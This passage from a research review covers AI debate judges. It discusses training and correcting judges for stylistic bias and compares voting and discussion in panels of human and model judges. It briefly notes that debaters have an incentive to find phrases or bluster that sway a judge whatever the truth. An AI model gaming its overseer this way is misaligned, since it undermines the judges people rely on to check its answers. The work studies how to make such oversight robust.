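Developers can try to train away a judge's known weaknesses. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 examples from Michael's human debates. Training it only on which answer was right made it more accurate, but training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it less accurate. Showing GPT-4 Turbo a few solved debates, without any training, raised its accuracy by about 6 points. These examples taught the judges which side was right in general. A more direct way to teach a judge that tone shouldn't change the verdict would be to show it confident and hesitant versions of the same argument, which these examples didn't include.

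Soumik's review of earlier work cites evidence from Park and colleagues that training on data designed to counter a bias can make model judges less biased. The review also describes a method that Dubois and colleagues developed to correct scores for length after judging. The method estimates how much length affects a model's win rate, then calculates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

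The same correction could apply to emphatic wording in debates. If emphasis adds 6 percentage points to any debater's expected reward, a developer could subtract 6 points when a debater is emphatic. But debaters may be emphatic because they have strong evidence, and the correction would then penalize them for being right. It also covers only the styles someone thought to measure, so a debater that no longer gains from saying "definitely" still has an incentive to find other phrases that sway the judge.

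### Panels of judges

Panels help when judges make different mistakes. In Khan's experiments, taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4 Turbo raised its accuracy on debates by 4 points, and adding more votes didn't raise it further. Majority voting slightly lowered accuracy with consultancy, possibly because the judge was making the same mistake each time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compared several ways of combining judges' votes. In weighted voting, each vote counts in proportion to the judge's confidence, so one judge who is 90% confident can outvote two who are 40% and 45% confident. The researchers calculated what groups of human judges would have decided before and after reading a debate. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% with weighted voting and from 43.1% to 62.5% with simple voting.

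Most of that improvement came from the debates. Individual judges in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so weighted voting added about 4 points and simple voting about 1. If there were 72 groups, as the percentages suggest, weighting the votes produced only two more correct verdicts than counting them equally. Weighting also depends on confident judges being right more often. They were in this study, but if a debater's bluster makes judges confidently wrong, weighting would magnify the error.

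Model judges didn't benefit significantly from the debates. Weighted votes by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were correct 52.5% of the time before the debates and 55.3% afterward, while votes by seven copies went from 63.1% to 62.1%. The test was hard because in half of these panels, most of the copies had been given a false belief.

Discussion among judges didn't make people more accurate, and it sometimes made models less accurate. Human judges were right 63.0% of the time before talking to one another and 62.2% afterward. When three copies of Claude had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Even on panels with a well-informed majority, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

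The researchers looked at what happened to judges who were in the minority when discussion began. This is how often they switched when the panel didn't have to agree:

| Panel | Minority judges who gave up the right answer | Minority judges who gave up the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
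| Seven judges, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In panels of identical models, judges who started out right gave in more often than judges who started out wrong, even though they were more confident on average. The researchers suggest that wrong positions may have been more persuasive, or that judges may have held the planted false beliefs more firmly. The difference wasn't statistically significant once the researchers accounted for confidence.

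Mixed panels reversed the pattern. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, a significant change. But each judge in the mixed panels also had a different persona, so either the personas or the variety of models could explain the improvement.

A discussion among judges is in effect another debate, so a judge who argues forcefully may sway the rest. Independent votes avoid that. Independent votes from a mixed panel might be the most promising combination, but the study didn't test it. Panels of three or seven judges also require three or seven times as much judging, which matters when training requires a verdict on every debate.
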